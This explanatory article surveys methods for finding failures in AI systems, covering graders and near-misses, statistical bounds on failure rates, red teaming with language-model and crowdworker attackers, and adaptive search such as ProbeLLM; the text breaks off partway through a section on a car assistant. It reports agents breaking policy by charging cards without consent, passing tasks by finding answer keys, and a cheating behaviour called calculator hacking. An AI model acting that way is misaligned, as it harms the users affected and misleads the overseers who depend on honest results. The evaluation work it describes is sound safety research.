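# How evaluators of AI systems search for failures, and how the methods compare

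## What a search for failures is, and why a success rate is not enough

An evaluator of an AI system gives it a set of tasks, checks each result, and usually reports the success rate, which is the share of tasks the system completed correctly. In a search for failures, the evaluator looks for cases in which the system does something unacceptable, including cases counted as successes in the ordinary check, and then tries to work out what those cases have in common.

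### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose an agent handles bookings for an airline. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can look up and change records as well as write text. A customer asks to move a flight to Friday. The airline's policy requires the agent to state the change fee and get the customer's agreement before charging the card. In tests like this, another language model often plays the customer, and the bookings are in a practice database.

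The agent under evaluation is the *target system*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model together with the software that passes it instructions and carries out its tool calls. The full record of messages, tool calls and results from each attempt at the task is the *trajectory*, which many evaluators call a transcript. The *grader* assigns the score. In this example, it is a few lines of code that check the database at the end for a Friday reservation. The agent's closing message doesn't affect the score, because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when no booking exists.

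This grader doesn't check the trajectory. If the agent charged the fee without asking, the reservation would look the same as if it had asked, and the run would pass. To catch that, a person or a *judge model* has to check the trajectory against the policy. A judge model is a language model that decides whether an output or a trajectory is acceptable. Code is cheap to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it checks only what its author thought of. A judge model can assess open-ended material, but its verdicts can vary between runs, and Anthropic advises developers to calibrate these models against human experts.

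*Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. Many of the transcripts are as long as a novel. The pass rate had combined different kinds of failure. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%, neither of which is evidence that the agent lacked the skill.

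### Four kinds of result

The grader's pass or fail is one verdict on an output. Whether the output was acceptable, by the standard of the people who would have to rely on it, is another. Suppose that a grader passes 80 outputs out of 100, and that careful reviewers then go through all 100 with a stricter standard in hand. The numbers here are invented:

| | Acceptable by the stricter standard | Unacceptable by the stricter standard |
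|---|---|---|
| Grader records a pass (80) | 60 sound passes | 20 near-misses |
| Grader records a fail (20) | 5 false failures | 15 true failures |

A *near-miss*, such as the booking with the unapproved charge, is an output that the grader counts as correct even though the system reached it in an unacceptable way. A *false failure* is an acceptable output that the grader counts as a failure. The standard is "stricter" in that it considers more of what matters, so it can also pass an output that a crude grader failed.

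The success rate in the table is 80%. Another system with 79 sound passes and one near-miss in 100 outputs would have the same rate. If *a* is the number of sound passes, *b* the number of near-misses, *c* the number of false failures and *n* the number of outputs, the success rate is (*a* + *b*)/*n*. It fixes only the sum of *a* and *b*, so *b* could be anything from 0 to 80. The rate of acceptable outputs is (*a* + *c*)/*n*. The two rates differ by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, which is 15 points in the table. They can also agree by accident. A grader with 20 near-misses and 20 false failures would get the overall rate right while misjudging 40 of the 100 outputs.

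A developer who looks for problems by opening only the failed runs will find the true failures and the false ones, but will never see a near-miss.

Real evaluations produce such gaps. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) had agents arrange care for simulated patients and checked separately whether each agent reached the required outcomes and whether it followed the rules, such as getting permission before sharing records. Of 1,974 runs by 14 models, 921 reached every outcome, and 254 of those broke at least one rule. The strict standard requires both reaching the outcomes and following the rules, so the false-failure cell is empty. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but both scored 52.5% under the strict standard. About 36% of Opus's passes were near-misses, compared with about 20% of Grok's.

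The number of near-misses an evaluator finds depends on who wrote the stricter standard. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a correct end state reached through violations a "corrupt success", and reports that these range from about 27% of successes for GPT-5 to 78% for a Mistral model on airline tasks. But some rules matter more than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which looked for violations in runs with perfect scores, lists 449 instances of an agent writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. This breaks the protocol, but most customers would never notice. Anthropic warns against graders that insist on a fixed sequence of steps, because agents often find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. That warning is fair for rules about the order of tool calls, but it applies much less to a rule like "ask before charging the card", which should hold on any route.

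False failures can be just as numerous. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, though the airline might not find that acceptable. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, the same model first scored 42%. The test had several faults, including a grader that rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. The model scored 95% after the faults were repaired and the software around it was replaced with a less restrictive version. Because both changes were made together, the whole increase cannot be attributed to fixing the grader and the tasks.

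Tests in coding benchmarks can reject correct code or accept incorrect code. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs and grades the fix by running tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject working code. OpenAI chose those problems because models failed them, so this figure can't be applied to the rest, but the faulty problems it found make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI's later audit of the successor, SWE-Bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, classifies about 30% of the tasks as broken. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. Human engineers identified tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review led by AI agents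 did so in 4.1%.

### Failure cases and failure modes

A *failure case* is one recorded instance in which the target system did something unacceptable, such as the airline agent charging a customer's card without asking. A *failure mode* is a pattern that many cases share, such as a tendency to charge cards without asking when customers sound impatient. Knowing the mode is more useful because it suggests what to repair and where to expect the next case.

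*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines failure cases and failure modes for questions with known answers. A verifier V compares the model's output f(x) on test input x with the reference answer r(x), and returns 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. The input x is a failure case when V(f(x), r(x)) = 0. A failure mode is a subset of the failure cases that share a mechanism, not merely a topic. Ten wrong answers on chemistry therefore need not form a mode, but wrong answers on ten different subjects might if the model overlooked the word "not" each time.

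Two searches can rank differently depending on whether we count failures or failure modes. Huang and colleagues suggest a measure that counts at most m failures from each mode, so a search that finds n_k failures in each mode k scores the sum of min(n_k, m) over all modes. If m is 5, a search that finds 60 failures of one mode scores 5, while a search that finds 20 failures spread evenly over four modes scores 20.

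The number of failure modes, however, always depends on how someone groups the failing cases. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) describes the same difficulty with ordinary software. Programmers speak of "the fault" behind a failure, but they identify it by the change that made the failure go away, and countless other changes would have worked too. Two teams debugging the same program may therefore list different faults.

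### Whether a failure exists, and how often it occurs

Some searches aim to show that a system can fail in a certain way. One genuine case is enough, no matter how much effort it took to find. The evaluator may use any method, such as following a hunch, drawing on inside knowledge, or automatically generating a thousand variations of one question.

Other searches aim to estimate how often the system fails, and for these it matters a great deal how the inputs are chosen. The evaluator has to specify which users, requests and conditions the estimate covers, then sample from them by a known method. Inputs chosen because they looked likely to cause failures will cause more of them than ordinary inputs, so an estimate based on them will be too high.

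An experiment at DeepMind shows how much a measured failure rate can depend on the choice of inputs. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to flag offensive replies. With a simple prompt, the question-writing model produced half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. The researchers then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. The rate rose above 40%, although the chatbot and the classifier had not changed. Both percentages depend on the question-writer as well as the chatbot, so neither measures how often the chatbot offends its users. Much of the higher rate came from repeating one discovery, since 78% of the trained model's questions contained the word "invisible",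 as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

Frankl and colleagues call the two approaches *debug testing*, in which the tester probes where failures seem likely, and *operational testing*, in which the tester feeds the program inputs in the proportions expected in real use and waits for failures. Only operational testing gives a defensible estimate of reliability, and only if those proportions are right. In their mathematical models, neither approach was generally better for improving a program, partly because a method that is good at finding failures can spend its effort on bugs that almost never cause failures in use. But they measured a bug's importance only by how often it causes a failure, not by how much harm the failure does. Where one rare failure could do great harm, it makes sense to search for it, even though the search yields no rate.

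Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a success rate for attacks on AI systems is meaningful only if the evaluator defines what counts as a successful attack, which distribution of harmful requests the rate covers, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The scores that the judge gives the replies must then match that definition of success. According to the paper, researchers often go straight from a vague notion such as "safety" to a set of prompts and a percentage.

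### A short history of testing for failure

The idea that a tester should try to break things is much older than language models. Its best-known form comes from Glenford Myers's 1979 book on software testing. A chapter of a later edition, *The Psychology of Testing*, defines testing as running a program "with the intent of finding errors", because people who set out to show that a program works will drift, without noticing, towards tests that it passes. The third edition of Myers's *The Art of Software Testing* (2012) still defines a successful test case as one that makes the program fail. One of its examples, which would fit in the near-miss cell, is a payroll program that prints every correct paycheck but also prints checks for employees who do not exist. Since nobody can try every input, the chapter on *Test-Case Design* covers how to choose the subset of tests with the highest probability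 of detecting the most errors.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this approach to language models with a method named CheckList. The tester lists abilities that a task needs, such as handling negation, and writes templates that generate many simple sentences to test each one. Some tests have a known right answer. Others change a sentence in a way that should not affect the model's answer, such as swapping one city for another, or in a way that should shift the answer in a known direction. One of the models they tested was BERT, which they had trained to tell positive from negative reviews. It was right on 91.5% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, but it failed on 74% of CheckList's sentences with neutral words between the negation and the word of praise. Commercial products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on almost all of those sentences.

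The method also helped people find more bugs. In a two-hour trial with 18 practitioners in groups of six, those with the list of abilities and the templates found an average of 6.2 significant bugs each, compared with 2.2 for those working unaided. The participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but a new rater's totals were nearly identical.

Red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to expose its weaknesses, became a large-scale method for language models in 2022. Perez and colleagues used a model as the attacker. At Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, used 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to "make the AI behave badly". At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, so each turn gave two chances to catch a failure. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks.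 The resulting data is useful for cataloguing failures but would be a poor basis for estimating what the public encounters. Comparisons between the models are more reliable, because the researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which one they had.

### Where evidence of failure comes from

Evaluators have since added other sources to these. Some still write or generate inputs until the system fails. Some audit the trajectories of agents that passed, looking for skipped checks and broken rules. Others look for *unearned passes*, near-misses in which the pass does not show the ability the task was meant to measure, for example because the agent found the answer key. When a problem has one right answer, reviewers can check whether the reasoning supports it. Software maintainers reject some code that passed every automatic test, and their reasons are also evidence.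 User complaints can expose problems that the developer never thought to measure, although Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse and self-selected.

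## What can be inferred from failures found, or from finding none

Suppose an evaluator gives the airline agent 300 bookings to change, and the agent never charges a card without asking. Another evaluator attacks the same agent for a week and finds 40 ways to make it charge cards without permission. The first result gives only an upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use, provided that the 300 bookings resemble the agent's real work. Getting a similar bound from the second result would require extra sampling.

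### When no test fails

Let *p* be the agent's true failure rate, meaning the chance that it fails on one booking picked at random from real use. It gets through one booking with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent bookings with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 5%, the chance of 300 clean bookings would be about 2 in 10 million, so we can dismiss that value. If *p* were 0.1%, the chance would be 74%, so we can't dismiss that one. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that gives a clean record a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

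*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. For *n* = 300, the bound is about 1%. *SignalCount* (2026) derives a 90% bound the same way and gets 2.303/*n*, or about 0.8% for 300 tests.

Three hundred clean tests can't exclude any failure rate below 1%, and a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 unapproved charges in a million bookings. The number of clean tests needed to support a claim that the rate is below some tolerance *ε* is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *ε*), rounded up. That is 299 tests for a tolerance of 1%, and about 3 million for one in a million. A system that fails 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 tests, according to *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026). A developer who insists on a clean record will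 therefore usually reject such a system, although its failure rate is half the tolerance.

Treating zero observed events as zero risk is an old mistake. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the classic warning. It describes the same problem in clinical trials, where a treatment's complications may not have occurred yet.

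The bound applies only to the kind of use the tests were drawn from. If all 300 bookings came from patient customers, the 1% does not apply to impatient ones. The tests must also be independent. Suppose the evaluator wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times. If the agent handles every rewording of a request alike, the evaluator has effectively run only 30 tests, and the bound rises to 9.5%.

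The upper limit on a false alarm rate can depend heavily on what is counted as one case. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation method raised no false alarms on 20 components where there was nothing to find, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%. Counting each component separately under each test condition gives 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper treats this finer count as only descriptive. It doesn't extend either limit to new kinds of component.

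The evaluator also has to detect the failures that occur. If a judge model catches only half of them, a true failure rate of 2% looks like 1%, so 300 apparently clean results rule out only rates above about 2%.

### Repeated attempts

A failure rate that is small for one attempt can become a large risk over many. The chance of no failure in *K* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the chance of at least one is

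1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 100, the chance of no failures is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the chance of at least one is 63%. The evaluator who saw 300 bookings without a failure therefore can't rule out a 63% chance that the agent will charge somebody without asking in its next 100 bookings.

The formula applies only to a fixed *p*, but *p* usually varies between test items. Suppose an evaluator has 100 harmful requests and wants to know how often a chatbot complies. The *one-shot rate* is the share of requests on which a single attempt gets a harmful answer, and the *at-least-once rate* is the share on which at least one of *K* attempts does. If every request has a 1% chance on every attempt, the expected one-shot rate is 1% and the expected at-least-once rate for *K* = 100 is 63%. If instead one request always works and the other 99 never do, both rates are 1%, however many attempts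 the evaluator makes. Converting one rate into the other therefore requires knowing how the chances vary between items, and comparing methods that made different numbers of attempts can be badly unfair.

When a task has several steps, the risk also depends on what happens after an unsuccessful attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of dangerous abilities, where evaluators fear that the agent will complete the task. Evaluators often split such a task into milestones and start the agent at each one. Suppose the agent has a chance *p* of passing each of *k* milestones and makes *B* attempts in total. If every unsuccessful attempt sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is roughly *Bp*^*k*. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, the chance is roughly (*Bp*)^*k*/*k*!. With four milestones, *p* = 0.001 and 100 attempts,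 the chance is about 1 in 10 billion in the first case and 4 in a million in the second.

The same clean record can therefore support very different claims. Suppose an agent made ten attempts at each of four milestones and never succeeded. If the agent always starts over, those 40 results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task within 169 further attempts is at most 1%. If it keeps its progress between attempts, the same bound holds for only 10 further attempts.

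These figures hold only if the agent's chances of success are no better in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened so far. Suppose an agent succeeds at everything on one occasion in ten and fails at everything on the rest. Its average chance of passing each of two milestones on the first attempt is 10%. Treating the attempts as independent would give it a 1% chance of passing both in two attempts, but its real chance is 10%.

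### Forecasting rare failures in large-scale use

A test of a thousand queries will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million queries, but a popular chatbot answers far more than a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response. This may be one in 10,000 for a query that the model refuses nearly every time.

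If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and users send each query once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), which is the at-least-once formula with a different *p* for each query. The few most dangerous queries often account for much of this chance, so the researchers forecast how dangerous the worst query will be as the number of queries grows.

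They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score often lies on a straight line when plotted against that score. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Under this fit, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln *p* for the worst query by a constant factor.

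In an example with invented numbers, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The values of −ln *p* are 13.8 and 9.2, so the tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln *p* by about two thirds. If the same factor holds for further tenfold increases, −ln *p* is 6.1 for the worst query in 10,000, a probability of 0.2%, and 4.1 for the worst in 100,000, a probability of 1.7%, which is far higher than for any query in the test.

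Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some misses must have been very large.

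The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which the experiment guaranteed by drawing both from the same pool. Real attackers change their queries when the old ones fail, and the researchers did not study such changes. They also did not check forecasts for deployments with more than about a thousand times as many queries as the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found the forecast much less reliable on real prompts. They measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, using prompts that users had sent to a chatbot and that a filter had marked as toxic. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

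In that example they had split the prompts at random into 250 for the test and 2,050 to stand for deployment, so a shift in queries can't explain the shortfall. Schwarzer and Niekum point to two other ways the line can mislead. The true curve may bend beyond the range of the test, or the test may happen to lack the kind of prompt that produces the worst results, in which case the line describes only the other kinds. A kind that makes up 0.3% of prompts has a 47% chance of being absent from a test of 250, but is almost certain to appear among 2,050.

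*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from a random 30% of 7,725 queries to the remaining 70%. The queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so almost every request would have had paraphrases on both sides of the split, which made the problem easier.

### Failure modes that nobody has seen yet

A developer may know how to handle the failure modes that testing has exposed, and worry more about those it has missed. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next observation will belong to a new category. It is the number of categories seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If an evaluator has sorted 200 failures into modes, and 12 of those modes have appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next failure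 will be of a new mode is 12/200, or 6%.

A count of failures already seen can help estimate what is unseen, because it shows how often a failure would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. This is true of exactly 12 of the 200 failures.

If mode *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the expected value of the estimate after *n* observations is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n* − 1) over all modes. The expected chance that the next observation is of a new mode is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*. Each term in the first sum is slightly larger, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

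The 6% is the chance that the next *failure* will be of a new kind, because its denominator is the 200 failures. If those failures came from 10,000 runs, the chance that the next *run* will produce a new kind of failure is 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

Two hundred observations is also a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews a mathematical guarantee for the estimate that includes a margin of √(ln(4/*γ*)/*N*), where *γ* is the accepted chance of error and *N* is the number of observations. For *N* = 200 and *γ* = 5%, this margin is about 15 percentage points. The typical error is smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution, but 6% is still not a firm limit.

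In *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the estimate to reports from people testing software before release. They treat each report as an observation and each distinct defect as a category. They call the result a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user will encounter a defect that testing missed, and recommend that developers keep testing until this bound falls below the risk they can tolerate.

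The bound holds only on average, as their own simulation shows. They invented a program with 20 bugs, each accounting for 5% of users' encounters with bugs, and drew reports at random many times over:

| Reports | Average estimate | Average true value | How often the estimate was at least the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.28% | 27.66% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.09% | 7.65% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

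A 95% upper bound should cover the true value at least 95% of the time. With 25 reports, this one did so only slightly more than half the time. The 89% in the last row is no better, because with 100 reports, testing had found all 20 bugs in about 89% of the simulations, and any estimate covers a true value of zero. In the rest, at least one bug remained, accounting for 5% of encounters. The estimate could cover that only if at least five bugs had exactly one report each, and the average was about 0.6, so it was too low in nearly every simulation where bugs remained. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas mention that developers can add a margin for sampling error, and for a release decision that margin is essential.

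The reports must also reflect how many users encountered each bug. Bug archives don't, because people seldom report a bug that someone else has already reported. An archive with one entry per bug would give an estimate of 100%, however thorough the testing had been. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas recommend automatic crash data instead. Since every simulated user encounters a bug, the figures in the table are shares of encounters. To convert them to shares of users, a developer would have to count the users who encountered no bugs.

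A developer who checks the estimate after every test and stops once it seems low enough will sometimes stop when it is low only by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs an upper bound whose guarantee holds no matter when the developer decides to stop.

Their method works like a series of bets. Before each test, a gambler bets that the chance of a new failure mode has fallen below some value *u*. If the chance is still *u* or more, the bets don't make money on average, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. If the stake does reach that level, the developer can conclude that the chance is below *u*. With *u* = 5% and the largest bet the method allows, a test with no new mode multiplies the stake by 1.05, and a test with a new mode cuts it to a twentieth.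 Sixty-two tests in a row without a new mode are then enough, compared with 59 under the zero-failure formula. The full method requires more than 62 because it spreads the stake over many bet sizes and starting points.

On records of real sessions with coding agents, the bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated looks, and even than an uncorrected one, which is valid for only a single look. Its basic version requires tests drawn from the use the developer expects and a consistent way to decide whether a failure is new.

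### How quickly a list of failure modes fills up

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how many failures one has to read to find every type. They collected 3,211 runs in which several language models debated a question over more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. They used language models to read the runs and built a taxonomy with six broad categories, such as failing to recover from an error, and 26 fine-grained labels. Then they drew random samples of the runs and measured how much of the taxonomy appeared in each sample.

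Fifty runs recovered every broad category but only 80.8% of the fine-grained labels, or about 21 of the 26. Two hundred runs recovered 91.9% of the labels, 500 recovered 95.4% and 2,000 recovered 99.2%. The last few labels required large samples because they are rare. For example, an agent misread a tool's output in only 14 of the 3,211 runs. A random sample of 50 runs has about a 20% chance of including at least one of those 14, and even a sample of 500 has a 9% chance of including none.

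The early appearance of the six broad categories is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had specified them at the start. The percentages also measure progress towards a list made from the same 3,211 runs, so the full set recovers 100% of the labels by construction. This is no evidence that another thousand runs would add no new labels. A better check came from people who described the errors in 200 runs without seeing the taxonomy. About 93% of the errors they named fitted one of the fine-grained labels, and 98% fitted a broad category.

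Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) had earlier proposed in *The Architecture of Errors* that, within one area of use, the number of known failure modes grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures examined. If growth is close to that limit, and at the rate they consider a cautious assumption, finding five more modes requires examining about 15 times as many failures, and ten more about 220 times as many. They acknowledged that they worked from the final sizes of published taxonomies and had no curves showing how such lists grow.

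Pitre and colleagues' samples provide one, although they mix eight datasets instead of following a single deployment. Going from 50 runs to 500 added about four labels, close to what the proposed rate predicts for a tenfold increase. After that the curve flattened, which was inevitable with only 26 labels to find.

The missed fifth of the labels may account for less than a fifth of the failures, because rare labels are more likely to be missed. A developer who mainly wants to fix common problems could therefore learn a lot from 50 runs. But a rare kind of failure may do the most harm, and these counts don't measure severity.

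### Why a search does not give a rate

All of these calculations rely on random sampling. In an adaptive search, the evaluator uses each result to choose the next input. After one failure, the evaluator tries similar inputs, finds more failures, and keeps testing inputs of that kind. The share of inputs that cause failures then depends on the search as well as on the system, as it did in DeepMind's experiment with the question-writing model.

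The other calculations are unreliable too. A search that keeps returning to known failure modes will see few of them exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate will be low even if whole areas remain unsearched. Three hundred unsuccessful attacks don't show that the failure rate in ordinary use is below 1%, because the attacker may have been looking in the wrong place. Jones and colleagues make this point about methods that optimise inputs to produce a behaviour, and add that these methods can find cases too rare to matter in practice.

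Evaluators can estimate the failure rate in real use by choosing test inputs with known probabilities and correcting for them afterwards. Suppose that impatient customers make 1% of real bookings, but the evaluator gives them half of 1,000 tests because the agent seems to handle them badly. The agent fails in 100 of their 500 tests and in 5 of the 500 with other customers. The raw failure rate is 10.5%. Weighting each group by its share of real bookings gives 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.2%. Statisticians call this method *importance sampling*. It works only if every kind of input that occurs in real use had some chance of being selected. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous, even in a test.

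In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies, using as few as 200 evaluations. They start with random prompts, keep the fraction that produced the most extreme replies, generate variations that are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each round keeps the top 10%, and after three rounds half of the prompts exceed the level of interest, the probability of exceeding it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. But the starting prompts came from a mathematical recipe for combining tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The probabilities are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

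The most direct remedy is to use the search to find a failure mode, then count how often it occurs in a fresh random sample of real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took a uniform sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used these counts as forecasts and, after the release, compared them with what the model did in real conversations.

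They also tried to forecast from prompts that OpenAI had selected because earlier models misbehaved on them. For kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered and whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the random sample correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. The selected prompts did so in 7 of 13, about as well as guessing. But the random sample predicted the rates themselves no better overall than the assumption that the new model would behave like the previous one. It did better mainly where the rate had changed a lot.

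Its largest error involved a form of cheating the researchers call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including the tools available to the model. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

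## Searching for inputs that make a system fail

Suppose the airline wants to know what kinds of messages lead its agent to charge a card without asking. If this happens once in 10,000 bookings, a random sample of a few hundred will probably contain no examples. A controlled search finds examples sooner, but it can't measure how often they occur in ordinary use.

The evaluator first defines an *input space*, the set of tests the search can choose from, such as every combination of a request, a tone of voice and a kind of typing error. A program picks a combination, and a language model turns it into a message. The agent responds, and a grader or judge model scores the response. The program uses that score to choose the next test. It tries more messages like those that caused bad responses, and switches to something different after a run of good ones. When the budget runs out, the evaluator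 groups the failures into modes.

A search can't find anything outside its input space. If the space contains only single messages, the evaluator will never learn that the agent stops mentioning the fee after a long conversation.

### How ProbeLLM chooses the next question

ProbeLLM, a method from Huang and colleagues, looks for questions with known answers that a model gets wrong. It starts with benchmark questions that the model has failed and derives each new question from an earlier one, so the questions form a tree.

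The program can produce a new question in two ways. A *Macro* step looks for a new topic. The program converts each earlier question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It groups the embeddings into clusters and takes the most central question from each. It shows these questions to a language model, called the generator, and asks it for a question on a different topic.

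A *Micro* step keeps the topic and changes a detail of the question, such as a name or a quantity. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that replacing a single word in an everyday problem about cause and effect could make both people and models much more or less accurate.

The generator can run code and search the web to work out the right answer. The target model then answers the question, and a judge model compares the two answers.

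The program has to decide how to divide its tests between Macro and Micro steps. For each branch *v* it records the number of tests so far, *N*(*v*), and the number of failures among them, *E*(*v*). It then calculates

*E*(*v*)/*N*(*v*) + *β*√(ln *N*/*N*(*v*))

where *N* is the number of tests in both branches together, and takes its next step in the branch with the higher score. The first term is the branch's failure rate so far. The second is a bonus that is largest for a branch with few tests, and the constant *β* sets its weight.

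Suppose *β* is 1, and that 40 Micro tests have produced 20 failures and 10 Macro tests have produced 4. Micro has the higher failure rate, 50% against 40%, but its bonus is only 0.31, while Macro's is 0.63. Adding the bonus to the failure rate gives Micro a score of 0.81 and Macro a score of 1.03, so Macro gets the next test. If the system answered the next five Macro questions correctly, Macro's score would fall to 0.78 and Micro's would rise to 0.82, so the program would return to Micro. Within the chosen branch, the program uses the same rule to decide which earlier question to build on. Programs that play board games use this kind of procedure, called Monte Carlo tree search, to decide which moves to explore.

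Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 models, with 100 tests starting from each of five benchmarks. The models got between 31% and 90% of the new questions wrong. The share of Macro steps ranged from 27% to 82%, and a higher share was not consistently associated with more or fewer failures.

Huang and colleagues also compared ProbeLLM with two earlier methods, AutoDetect and PAIR, on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the benchmark, the model failed 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions, 38% to 67% of AutoDetect's, and 35% to 46% of PAIR's. AutoDetect identifies weak topics and writes harder questions about them. PAIR's designers built it to break safety training, and Huang and colleagues include it only as a reference point.

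To group the failures, the program first has a language model describe what went wrong in each one. It then embeds each question together with its description, so that failures with similar errors end up close together even if their topics differ somewhat, and looks for dense clusters. For each cluster, a language model reads a few typical failures and some from the cluster's edge, with each edge failure paired with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. The language model then writes a description of the failure mode. The pairs help it avoid describing the mode too broadly. For example, if the target model fails on dates before 1900 but not on later ones, "dates" is too broad a description.

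This process found 19 clusters for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 4 among its failures on the original benchmarks. But between 32% and 51% of each model's failures fitted no cluster, among the five models for which Huang and colleagues report this figure.

The results also depend on which model writes the questions. GPT-5.2 got 32% of them wrong when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 46% when Llama 3.3 70B did. Llama is the weaker model, so it may have written more faulty questions rather than found more weaknesses.

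### Breeding test messages for a car assistant

Many systems have no single right answer to check against. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that help drivers find places to go, including an industrial system from BMW. It describes each request by its content, such as the type of venue and its minimum rating, and by its style, such as politeness or slang. It also adds disturbances such as missing words, fillers like "hm", and words replaced by others that sound alike, because a car's speech recognition makes such mistakes. Thirteen such features give 11,664,000 combinations, too many to try them all.

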